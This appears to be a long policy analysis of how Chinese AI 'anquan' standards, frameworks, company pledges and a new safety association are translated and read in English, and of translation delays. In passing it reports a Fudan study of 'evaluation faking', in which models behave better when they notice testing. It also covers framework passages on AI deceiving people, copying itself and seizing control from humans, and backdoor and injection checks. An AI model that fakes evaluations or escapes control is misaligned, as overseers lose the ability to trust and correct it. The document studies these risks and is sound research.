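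The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, extremism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers, which matter for services such as medical information and psychological counseling.

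The core-values group therefore makes up only about a quarter of the list, but the tests give it more weight. Companies need a filtering library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three groups.

Testing starts with the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information." After filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

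To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. People put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and the company runs at least 1,000 through automated checks. In both tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. This threshold suggests that the drafters had in mind offensive or politically awkward answers that a company can correct later, since a regulator worried about recipes for nerve gas would be unlikely to accept one bad answer in ten.

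The refusal rules require companies to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test it on 300 or more from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. The permitted set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnicity and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a model that refuses every question about China will fail. Developers have to train the model to give acceptable answers, because a list of banned words is not enough.

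### Why companies follow a recommended standard

The standard is officially a recommendation, but it gets its force from a procedure called filing (备案, *bei'an*), which China set up under its 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) any service they offer the public that can shape opinion or mobilize people. The standard's introduction lists filing among the tasks it supports. AI Safety in China describes the standard as a de facto requirement, because companies must submit their keyword libraries and test data to the regulator.

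The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, including 133 in the previous two months. They had registered another 955 applications with local offices, a lighter procedure for products that use a model someone else has already filed. Every product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

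It is less clear how thoroughly companies do the tests. CSET (2025) doubted that they would follow the guidelines while rushing to release new models. The standard's 2024 predecessor let companies assess themselves or hire an outside assessor. They could also report that they did not meet a requirement, as long as they explained why.

The CAC is also China's main online censorship office. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the CAC would probably make any decision to block a model over safety concerns. The agency's work therefore includes both censoring speech and guarding against dangerous AI, and Chinese uses the same word for both.

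### Sorting the requirements into English

No single English label fits the whole standard. The table sorts its main requirements by the word an English reader would most likely use.

| Requirement | Likely English label | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers in medical, counseling and financial services | Safety | Covers only two of the 31 risks |
| Usage limits that guardians can set for minors | Safety | The service must also promote content considered healthy for minors |
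| Checks for backdoors, injection attacks and data theft | Security | CSET's title gives no hint of these |
| No discrimination, defamation or misuse of personal data | Consumer or civil rights protection | Some Western writers call this AI safety, others AI ethics |
| No promotion of terrorism, violence or pornography | Content moderation | Western companies filter this too, but Chinese officials define extremism more broadly |
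| No incitement to subversion and no harm to the national image | Censorship | The standard treats this as national security |

The backdoor clause is the closest the standard comes to Western research on advanced AI. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. Companies must check for backdoors regularly and remove any they find. The standard contains no test of whether a model can help build a weapon, deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer.

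### The China Media Project's objection

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western researchers were mistaking political control for what they themselves meant by safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had found evidence of similar thinking about catastrophic risks in a safety pledge signed by Chinese AI companies in December 2024.

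Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had also contributed to the standard, so Colville inferred that it was probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant by safety. A key body in drafting the standard had also helped write a set of sample test questions. In these, advocating human rights counted as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity." Under the same scheme, academic research or public art could count as extremism.

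Colville then tried three Chinese chatbots: Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. Colville asked them in English whether they could recommend any exchange programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. GLM-4.5 and R1 named no programs and praised the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Qwen3 named some but also praised government initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, GLM-4.5 denied that there was any such process.

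The test is small, with one question put to three models, another put to one of them, and no Western model for comparison. But the answers are what one would expect from the refusal rules. Models must be willing to discuss ethnicity but must not undermine national unity, and a bland official statement satisfies both rules. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the evasion came from the model and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. Foreigners who download such models may therefore also get the political training.

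The argument is weaker where it infers the companies' beliefs from the standard. A company that must satisfy the censor to operate will help write the censor's tests whatever its engineers think about catastrophic risk. Colville also counts Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, among those who see Chinese and Western views converging. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a 2024 article in which Sheehan explained that the Party's phrase about making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" had historically meant mainly national security and sovereign control over the technology. Sheehan argued that official usage had begun to change, which is compatible with most of what Colville found.

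### Chinese texts that do name loss of control

Some Chinese documents do use anquan for the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. One is the standard's forerunner, which TC260 released in February 2024 and CSET translated under the same English title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told companies to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no tests to this passage, and the draft national standard, which appeared three months later, omitted it. AI Safety in China confirmed that the final version omitted it too.

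The omission supports Colville on the most important point. When TC260 turned the document into a national standard, it kept the tests for speech but dropped the warning about advanced AI. TC260 did include loss of human control in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, but that framework is voluntary.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* found similar concerns at CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. A 2023 CAICT paper on governing large models discussed sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. CAICT also runs a platform that tests whether models violate "public order and morality," make "appeals for rights" or show "anti-human inclinations." The survey tentatively reads the last two tests as signs of concern about loss of control. An English-speaking institution would probably split these tests between a content moderation team and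 a safety team.

The same people may work on both safety and security. Yang Min, a computer science dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, led a study of "evaluation faking," in which AI models behave better when they notice that someone is testing them. The study found the behavior more often in more capable models, which is directly relevant to Western safety researchers. Fudan also helped draft the generative AI standard, whose tests are largely about speech, and the list of drafters includes a Yang Min, very likely the same person.

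### Opposite mistakes from the same word

A foreigner who reads "safety" in the English sense will give China too much credit. A Chinese official could say that Chinese companies have put more than a thousand AI services through mandatory anquan testing and mislead no one at home. Translated as "safety testing," the statement suggests tests for dangerous capabilities, which the standard doesn't contain. Someone comparing national policies might then rank China ahead of the United States on frontier AI safety because of a system built mostly to control content.

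Readers who distrust the word can make the opposite mistake and treat anquan as only a polite term for censorship. The CAICT paper, the Fudan study and the AGI article then all look like propaganda or routine cybersecurity, and no one in China seems to be thinking about loss of control. The standard's official English title encourages a milder form of this mistake, since "security requirements" sounds like protection against hackers and does not indicate that the standard also has rules on medical accuracy and children.

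Using "safety/security" everywhere, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does in its translated titles, at least shows readers that the Chinese is ambiguous. But it hides the political meaning just as much as either word alone does. It is more useful to check what would make a company fail to comply with a rule. A wrong dosage is a safety failure, and a stolen model is a security failure. If the failure is a candid answer about Taiwan, most English readers would call the rule censorship, whatever the document's title.

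Even careful readers can find it hard to act on these distinctions. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommends TC260 as a partner for foreign safety institutes that want to discuss standards, but advises against the CAC because of its central role in censorship. Yet TC260 is responsible for the tests that companies use when they file their models with the CAC.

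## China: safety guidance that reaches English late or not at all

Foreign readers wait months for an English translation of much of China's AI safety guidance, and Chinese officials have sometimes replaced the original by the time the translation appears.

### Two days for a speech, fifteen months for a plan

On April 25, 2025, Xi Jinping spoke at a Politburo study session on AI. The state news agency Xinhua published its Chinese account the next day and a short English story, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), on April 27. CSET's full English translation of the Chinese account is dated April 28, and Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, also translated the account in full. Within about a week, specialists were debating the speech in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, which directed readers to CSET's translation.

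The industry ministry's plan for AI standards took far longer to reach English. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) is dated June 5, 2024, and appeared on the government's website on July 2. CSET's translation is dated October 1, 2025.

The table compares these two documents with five others. Delays run from the day the full Chinese text became public. The dates come from CSET's translations and a summary CSET published in December 2025.

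| Document | Chinese text public | CSET translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua's account of the Politburo session on AI | April 26, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 2 days |
| TC260's technical document on generative AI services | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 35 days |
| Draft national standard on the same subject | May 17, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 202 days |
| Final national standard on the same subject | June 30, 2025 | May 28, 2026 | 332 days |
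| Industry ministry's guidelines on AI standards | July 2, 2024 | October 1, 2025 | 456 days |
| Draft standard on annotating training data | April 3, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 573 days |
| Final standard on annotating training data | Not found by December 19, 2025 | None by then | Still open |

The leader's speech reached English fastest, probably in part because the readout is only a page or two long. CSET's translation manager translated it, while an outside agency translated the final national standard, which runs to 44 pages in English.

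Seven documents from one translator can't show how late Chinese AI policy usually reaches English. CSET chose most of them as worth translating, so the sample leaves out texts that nobody chose. Other English versions also sometimes appeared before CSET's. The starting dates are uncertain too, since CSET dates the draft national standard May 17, 2024, and SESEC dates it May 23. Still, CSET had translated an October 2023 draft of the technical document in four weeks, so its translation of generative AI standards slowed down after early 2024, though it hasn't explained why.

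### What the late documents contain

The ministry's guidelines set targets for 2026 of more than 50 new national and industry standards and Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. They sort AI standards into seven groups, the last of which is "safety and governance". Foreign officials who wanted to know how China planned to influence international standards got the final text in English three months before 2026 began. The delay did less damage than it looks in the table, because CSET had already translated a draft.

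The draft national standard was more urgent because it was open for public comment. TC260 took comments until July 22, 2024, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024), and CSET's translation came out four and a half months later. A company with a chatbot would probably have paid for its own translation, but a university researcher or a small advocacy group might have had no chance to comment.

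The translation of that draft remained CSET's latest version until May 2026, almost seven months after the final standard took effect. Anyone who relied on it missed several changes. The draft, catalogued as State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), gives the 90 percent pass rate for a model's answers only in an appendix "for reference." The final version, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), includes it in the main requirements as well. It also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device and requires companies to write test questions in every language their service supports. The appendix on testing grew from four pages to 25.

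### A weapons clause that lasted for one version

Reading only one version of the documents in this series can mislead. TC260's technical document of February 2024 contains a passage on long-term risks that the later national standard lacks. In CSET's translation of the passage, companies must watch for the use of generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons." The technical document was finished, although TC260 soon began replacing it with the national standard.

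TC260 added the passage after the October 2023 draft and had removed it by May 2024. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* pointed out the removal to English readers.

Readers who relied on CSET's translations of the standard saw the changes late. From April 4 to December 5, 2024, CSET's newest translation contained the weapons clause, but for most of that time the newest Chinese text did not. Those who read only CSET's summary of the February version may never have learned about the clause, because the summary mentions a "notable addition" on supply chains but not the weapons clause, which was also an addition.

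TC260 dropped weapons misuse from its draft standard, then put it into its AI Safety Governance Framework less than four months later. Someone who read only the February draft could mistakenly report that China tells its chatbot companies to guard against biological weapons. The final standard alone could give the false impression that TC260 has no interest in the subject. The committee may have wanted the national standard to contain only what an assessor could test, and kept its longer-term worries for the Framework, but this is a guess because neither the draft nor the final standard includes an explanation.

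Knowing Chinese doesn't fully protect a reader from this mistake. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analyzed 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages. They collected the documents in April 2024, when the version with the weapons clause was current, and published in June 2025, two months after China issued a final standard without the clause. They cite the technical document for its rules on disclosure to users, which the final standard kept. But a researcher who reused their collection as evidence of Chinese concern about weapons could quote the deleted clause.

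### When the Chinese text is missing too

Translators can't start on a standard until its full text is available. In December 2025, CSET reported that China's standards body had "taken a step backward in transparency" and often withheld the full text of new generative AI safety standards for months. China issued three such standards in April 2025. The one on generative AI services went online on June 30, 66 days after it was issued. By December 19, nearly eight months after the standards were issued, CSET still hadn't found a public copy of the other two, which cover data annotation and training data. The generative AI services standard refers companies to both for more detail, and the training-data standard had been in force since November 1.

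The Chinese public couldn't read the standards either, so this is strictly a problem of access rather than translation, but it still affects what reaches English. On November 7, 2025, CSET published a translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. The final version had taken effect six days earlier, so the translated rules were already out of date.

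The final text isn't secret, although CSET could not find a free copy. A commercial website lists it as State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), displays the table of contents and offers to translate it to order, so people who will pay can apparently get it.

The two causes of delay can be separated for the standard on generative AI services. CSET's English translation appeared 398 days after the standard was issued. No Chinese text was public for the first 66 days, and the other 332 were translation delay. For the two missing standards, the whole wait up to December 2025 was due to lack of access.

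### The Framework arrived in English on the first day

The AI Safety Governance Framework reached English without such a delay. The CAC, the internet regulator that supervises TC260's work on it, released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025, both with an official English text. Foreign readers could still misjudge what the framework contained and how much force it had.

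TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its applications. The inherent risks include biased training data, opaque algorithms and planted backdoors. They also include foreign export restrictions that could cut off China's supply of chips, which few Western researchers would call a safety problem. The framework groups application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive risks include propaganda and the "information cocoons" that form when software shows people only what they already like.

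TC260 includes weapons misuse among the real-world risks, out of concern that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes tracing how customers use AI systems and keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training. It would also have developers register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, an idea close to Western proposals for regulating frontier AI.

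TC260 lists loss of human control last among the ethical risks, describing AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. The countermeasures for the ethical risks are much weaker than this description. One is to screen data and outputs for discrimination, which has no bearing on a system trying to escape its operators. The other is to equip AI in important sectors with emergency controls.

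A reader who searches the English text for "loss of control" will miss this passage, because its heading is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future." They will instead find a sentence about malfunctions in areas such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. In version 2.0, the phrase also appears in a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, where the danger is that terrorists gain that knowledge. Counting the phrase is therefore a poor way to judge how worried TC260 is about an AI takeover.

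### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 has a third class of risks, for wider effects on society and the environment such as job losses and energy use. It also has a system for grading risks by a model's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covers catastrophic risks in more depth. TC260 now worried that extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. On loss of control, it added a principle that humans should keep the final decision, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Both measures suit that risk better than anything in version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer also list excluding weapons data from training among the countermeasures, but version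 1.0 already included this in almost the same words.

Neither version is binding. In its announcement, the CAC called version 2.0 a technical document of the standards committee. But AGORA, the database that hosts the English text of version 1.0, lists that version as "enacted," which makes it sound like a law. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the American standards agency NIST, though they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster.

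Some evidence supports that expectation. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the list included plans for standards on loss of control, but describes it as unclear whether work was under way on one of them, a guide to building AI "guardrails." Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

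### Comparing the Chinese and English Frameworks

Sheehan and Singer mention the official English translations of the Framework but don't report any difference in substance from the Chinese. The most noticeable translation choice is in the title, where TC260 translated anquan as "safety", though it used "security" in the English title of its generative AI standard. TC260 may have chosen the word that foreign readers would recognize, or thought "safety" a better fit for a document that covers accidents and runaway AI.

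Commentators introduced clearer errors. In the week of the first release, the China Media Project translated the two classes of risk as "endemic generative AI risks" and "application generative AI risks." The Chinese headings it quotes refer to AI in general, and the Framework also covers systems such as self-driving cars. A year later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described version 1.0 as having three classes, the third including job losses and the electricity used by data centers. Although the official English text was easy to find online, a reader who trusted this account would underestimate how much TC260 had revised the Framework in a year, because version 1.0 has only two classes.

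Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework's main audience is domestic, though its official translation also raises the suspicion that it is mainly for show. The CAC launched version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer still take the suspicion seriously, because TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal.

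Chinese commentary suggests that the Framework's safety concerns were also meant for Chinese readers. Concordia AI describes four articles on version 1.0 in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity center. One researcher drew attention to the provisions on loss of human control, and experts at a national laboratory quoted warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Officials writing only for foreigners would have had little reason to explain these points to Chinese cybersecurity specialists. Foreigners who read only the official English Framework miss this discussion.

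### AI in the national emergency plan

On February 25, 2025, China released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, its first since 2005, which includes AI in a list of risks that officials should monitor. Concordia AI's English account says the list puts "AI safety" alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) translates the item as "artificial intelligence security" and places it next to earthquakes, network data security and infectious diseases. The second account makes AI sound more like a potential catastrophe because it mentions earthquakes rather than financial anomalies.

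Zhang and colleagues infer from the list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item in a list is weak evidence for this, especially as neither account reports that the plan defines an AI emergency. Their case is stronger when they add other official statements. Three days after the plan came out, a Politburo session on public security grouped AI with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. At the April session on AI, in CSET's translation, Xi called for "early warning for risks, and emergency response."

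The most practical document is TC260's emergency response guide for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Under the guide, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor for them, respond and then review what happened, the same four stages China uses for natural disasters. It also recommends automatically monitoring user inputs and model outputs.

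The ten categories come from an existing standard, and the incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Trivium China's headline emphasized content control instead (*TC260 releases genAI content control standard*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to precautions if a model proves dangerous enough. China has included AI in its emergency system but doesn't yet require tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

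### Are English-language experts neglecting these documents?

Specialists writing in English noticed most of these documents quickly. Geopolitechs wrote about the draft national standard within a week, and Trivium reported the emergency guide the next day. Sheehan and Singer's analysis of version 2.0 came out a month after its release. SESEC also reported on a meeting about drafting the generative AI standard, including a plan for trials based on companies' own assessments.

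But some of the fastest coverage is for subscribers only, including the Trivium notice and the Geopolitechs post on the draft standard. Summaries also leave out details that later prove important, as CSET's did with the weapons clause. A journalist or legislative aide can usually find out within days that a Chinese document exists, but may have to wait a year for a free full translation to check a summary against. CSET does accept requests to translate particular documents.

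## China: company pledges and an institute with two names

On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The organizer, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, works closely with CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, though they carry no penalties. Foreigners who grade AI companies on safety have to decide how much credit to give a pledge like this.

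### What the companies promised

AGORA hosts an English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company agrees to appoint a safety leader and team, and to have experts attack its models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming). It also agrees to protect training data and users' data, secure its infrastructure, and tell the public about its models' abilities and limitations. The sixth and last commitment is to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

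The English list of signatories translates some company names literally. DeepSeek (深度求索) appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything." MiniMax appears under its legal name, "Shanghai Xiyu." Someone who searches the page for "DeepSeek" will find nothing and could conclude that the company never signed. AGORA also dates the document December 1, three weeks too early, and does not record when the English text appeared.

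Five weeks after the signing, Singer (2025) published a detailed English analysis, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. It compares the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Both cover red-teaming, openness about models' abilities and limits, and internal safety organization, and some of the language is identical. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one.

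The pledges differ mainly in what a company does when a model turns out to be dangerous. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The Chinese companies agreed only to define "realistic safety risk baselines," and a baseline sounds more like a minimum standard than a point at which to stop. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to revive the economy. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure security, and it includes a line on open-source models, where Chinese companies are strong.

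Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* says the organizers quietly updated the list on their website. A foreign reader who counted only Seoul signatures that spring would have found only three of the 17 companies that had signed the Chinese pledge.

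### What came after the signatures

CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked how they had organized their safety teams and what data they used in safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT cited two American companies' published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged Chinese companies to share their own methods of evaluating risk.

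In July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions released an expanded version of the pledge, in Chinese and English, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, but described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. That makes it sound as if DeepSeek had backed out, but no list of company signatures accompanied the new text, and CAICT described work with the signatories as the next step. A reader objected in a comment that the companies had not yet been asked to sign anything, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed on a CAICT website how they had implemented the original pledge. If the comment is right, the article left out DeepSeek's disclosure.

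The sixth commitment in the expanded 2025 version no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and instead asks companies to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The organizers presented the revision as stronger on frontier risk, but it dropped the clause that came closest to addressing loss of control. Both the Chinese and the English omit the clause, so this isn't a translation error, but someone who knew only the 2024 text or only the summary of the 2025 text would miss the change.

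Two other differences do come from the English. The new English title has "Security and Safety" where the old one had only "Safety," although both Chinese titles use the single word anquan. In the Chinese preamble, keeping such promises is the key to 社会信任, the trust of society, while in the English it is a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community."

### How an English scorecard grades Chinese companies

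The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using evidence that the institute's staff collected up to June 3, 2026. The table compares the three Chinese companies with three American ones.

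| Area | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- |
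| Overall | C+ | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |

The institute reports that its staff applied "consistent search protocols" to every company, but it does not name the languages they searched in. If they searched only in English, even consistent searches would turn up more about companies that publish in English. The project did draw on some knowledge of China. Its appendix explains Chinese regulation and gives the original characters for a few legal terms, and one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, is a professor in Beijing.

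Even so, the appendix lists China's 2023 rules on generative AI twice, under two English titles, as though they were separate regulations. It appears to do the same with a set of AI ethics norms from 2021. These slips probably didn't affect any grades.

The institute also has no fixed rule for scoring missing evidence. It acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, outsiders struggle to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. In practice, missing evidence lowers a company's grades. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess in the Chinese companies' evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and gave all three an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek and Z.ai also failed on governance, although some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" and others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at either company. A 35-question survey gave companies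 a chance to fill such gaps, but of the three Chinese companies only Z.ai answered.

Trackers of published safety frameworks have a similar bias toward disclosure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records whether companies signed in Seoul, whether they have published a framework and how far they have implemented it. The rating for substantial implementation depends on the company's own survey response. xAI and Anthropic both had that rating in November 2025, but by the following summer's Index a reviewer considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding." SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the Index borrows, also rates companies on their public frameworks. A company that describes its safety procedures only to a Chinese ministry is likely to score poorly under any of these methods.

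The Future of Life Institute does warn its graders about this. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they respond to government expectations instead, and that they widely follow standards that are formally optional. But it also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. The graders were not very sympathetic. According to the institute, all three Chinese ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. One criticism was that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity."

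Language can't explain most of the low grades. xAI, for example, publishes in English and also failed. But the table suggests that disclosure matters. Alibaba and Z.ai scored higher than Meta on current harms, the area that relies most on testing the models themselves, but much lower on risk assessment, where the graders depended on what companies had published. DeepSeek scored poorly on both.

### Which Chinese documents would help DeepSeek?

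DeepSeek's overall score is 0.47, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The December 2024 pledge would add little to it. The pledge isn't among the Index's five indicators for voluntary cooperation, which include the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice. But the graders did give DeepSeek a little credit under safety frameworks for "signing" commitments. DeepSeek isn't one of the three Chinese companies known to have signed the Seoul text, so the graders had probably already counted the December pledge.

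DeepSeek's filings with the internet regulator wouldn't help much either. They could show that the company tests its chatbot for forbidden content, but the Index covers capabilities such as cyberattacks and self-replication. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses such dangers, but it is not evidence of what any particular company does.

The disclosure to CAICT might matter more. The graders raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's marks slightly for having dedicated safety teams, and CAICT had asked the signatories to describe theirs. If the graders raised DeepSeek's framework mark from zero to a D- (0.7 points) because of its disclosure, its overall score, which is an average of six areas, would rise by about 0.12 to 0.59. That would still be an F, since xAI failed with 0.65.

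To pass, DeepSeek would need to publish better evidence in several areas at once, such as a framework explaining what it would do if a model crossed a danger threshold, results from tests of hacking or weapons capabilities, and a policy protecting whistleblowers. These could be in Chinese, provided the graders found and read them. The institute states that DeepSeek has published no safety framework. Unless the institute's staff missed one in Chinese, better translation would not fill this gap, the largest in DeepSeek's record.

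### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

CAICT is also a founding member of the organization under whose name it released the expanded commitments. The organization's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network." The English name reverses the order of "development" and "safety," drops "research," and replaces "network" with "association."

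*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home. This is plausible, but the Chinese name is weak evidence of priorities, because it puts development before safety in line with official wording. Official Chinese documents, including the 2023 generative AI rules, call for equal emphasis on development and safety, in that order. A name that put safety first would have departed from this phrase, which might have made it harder to win government support.

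The reversal also seems to have come late. In September 2024, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," with "Development" first, as in the Chinese name. The English name may still be unsettled. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed the new body, called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article. Singer and colleagues think "Association" may have been meant to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States helped lead.

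CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, where it shared a statement on international cooperation. Singer and colleagues reprint the statement in both languages, and some of the differences resemble the one in the name. The English refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance," while the Chinese refers to AI development and safety governance. In the English version, the signatories would "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in the Chinese they would give early warning about such systems, with no mention of thresholds. This brings the English closer to the Seoul commitments, which center on thresholds. A foreign official who quoted the English version could credit the Chinese side with a more specific proposal than the one its Chinese readers saw.

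Still, most of the content matches. Both versions call for a scientific consensus on red lines and for the means to contain dangerous models. The Chinese version also names catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders didn't reserve those terms for foreign readers.

Foreign commentary often calls CnAISDA an institute, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* does. The label came partly from CnAISDA's founders, who described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Britain's institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 full-time staff, whereas in mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its listed address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its eight founding members include universities, state-backed laboratories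 and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Several members test AI models, but the association itself does not.

The association's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes and other experts. Its website, which was only in English, fits that role better than the word "research" in its Chinese name. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

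The institute's relationship to the government is unclear. Fu said it had government support. Singer and colleagues guessed that the support might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The head of one of the commission's centers spoke at the July plenary, which is consistent with their guess but doesn't confirm it.

### Are promises in Chinese more sincere?

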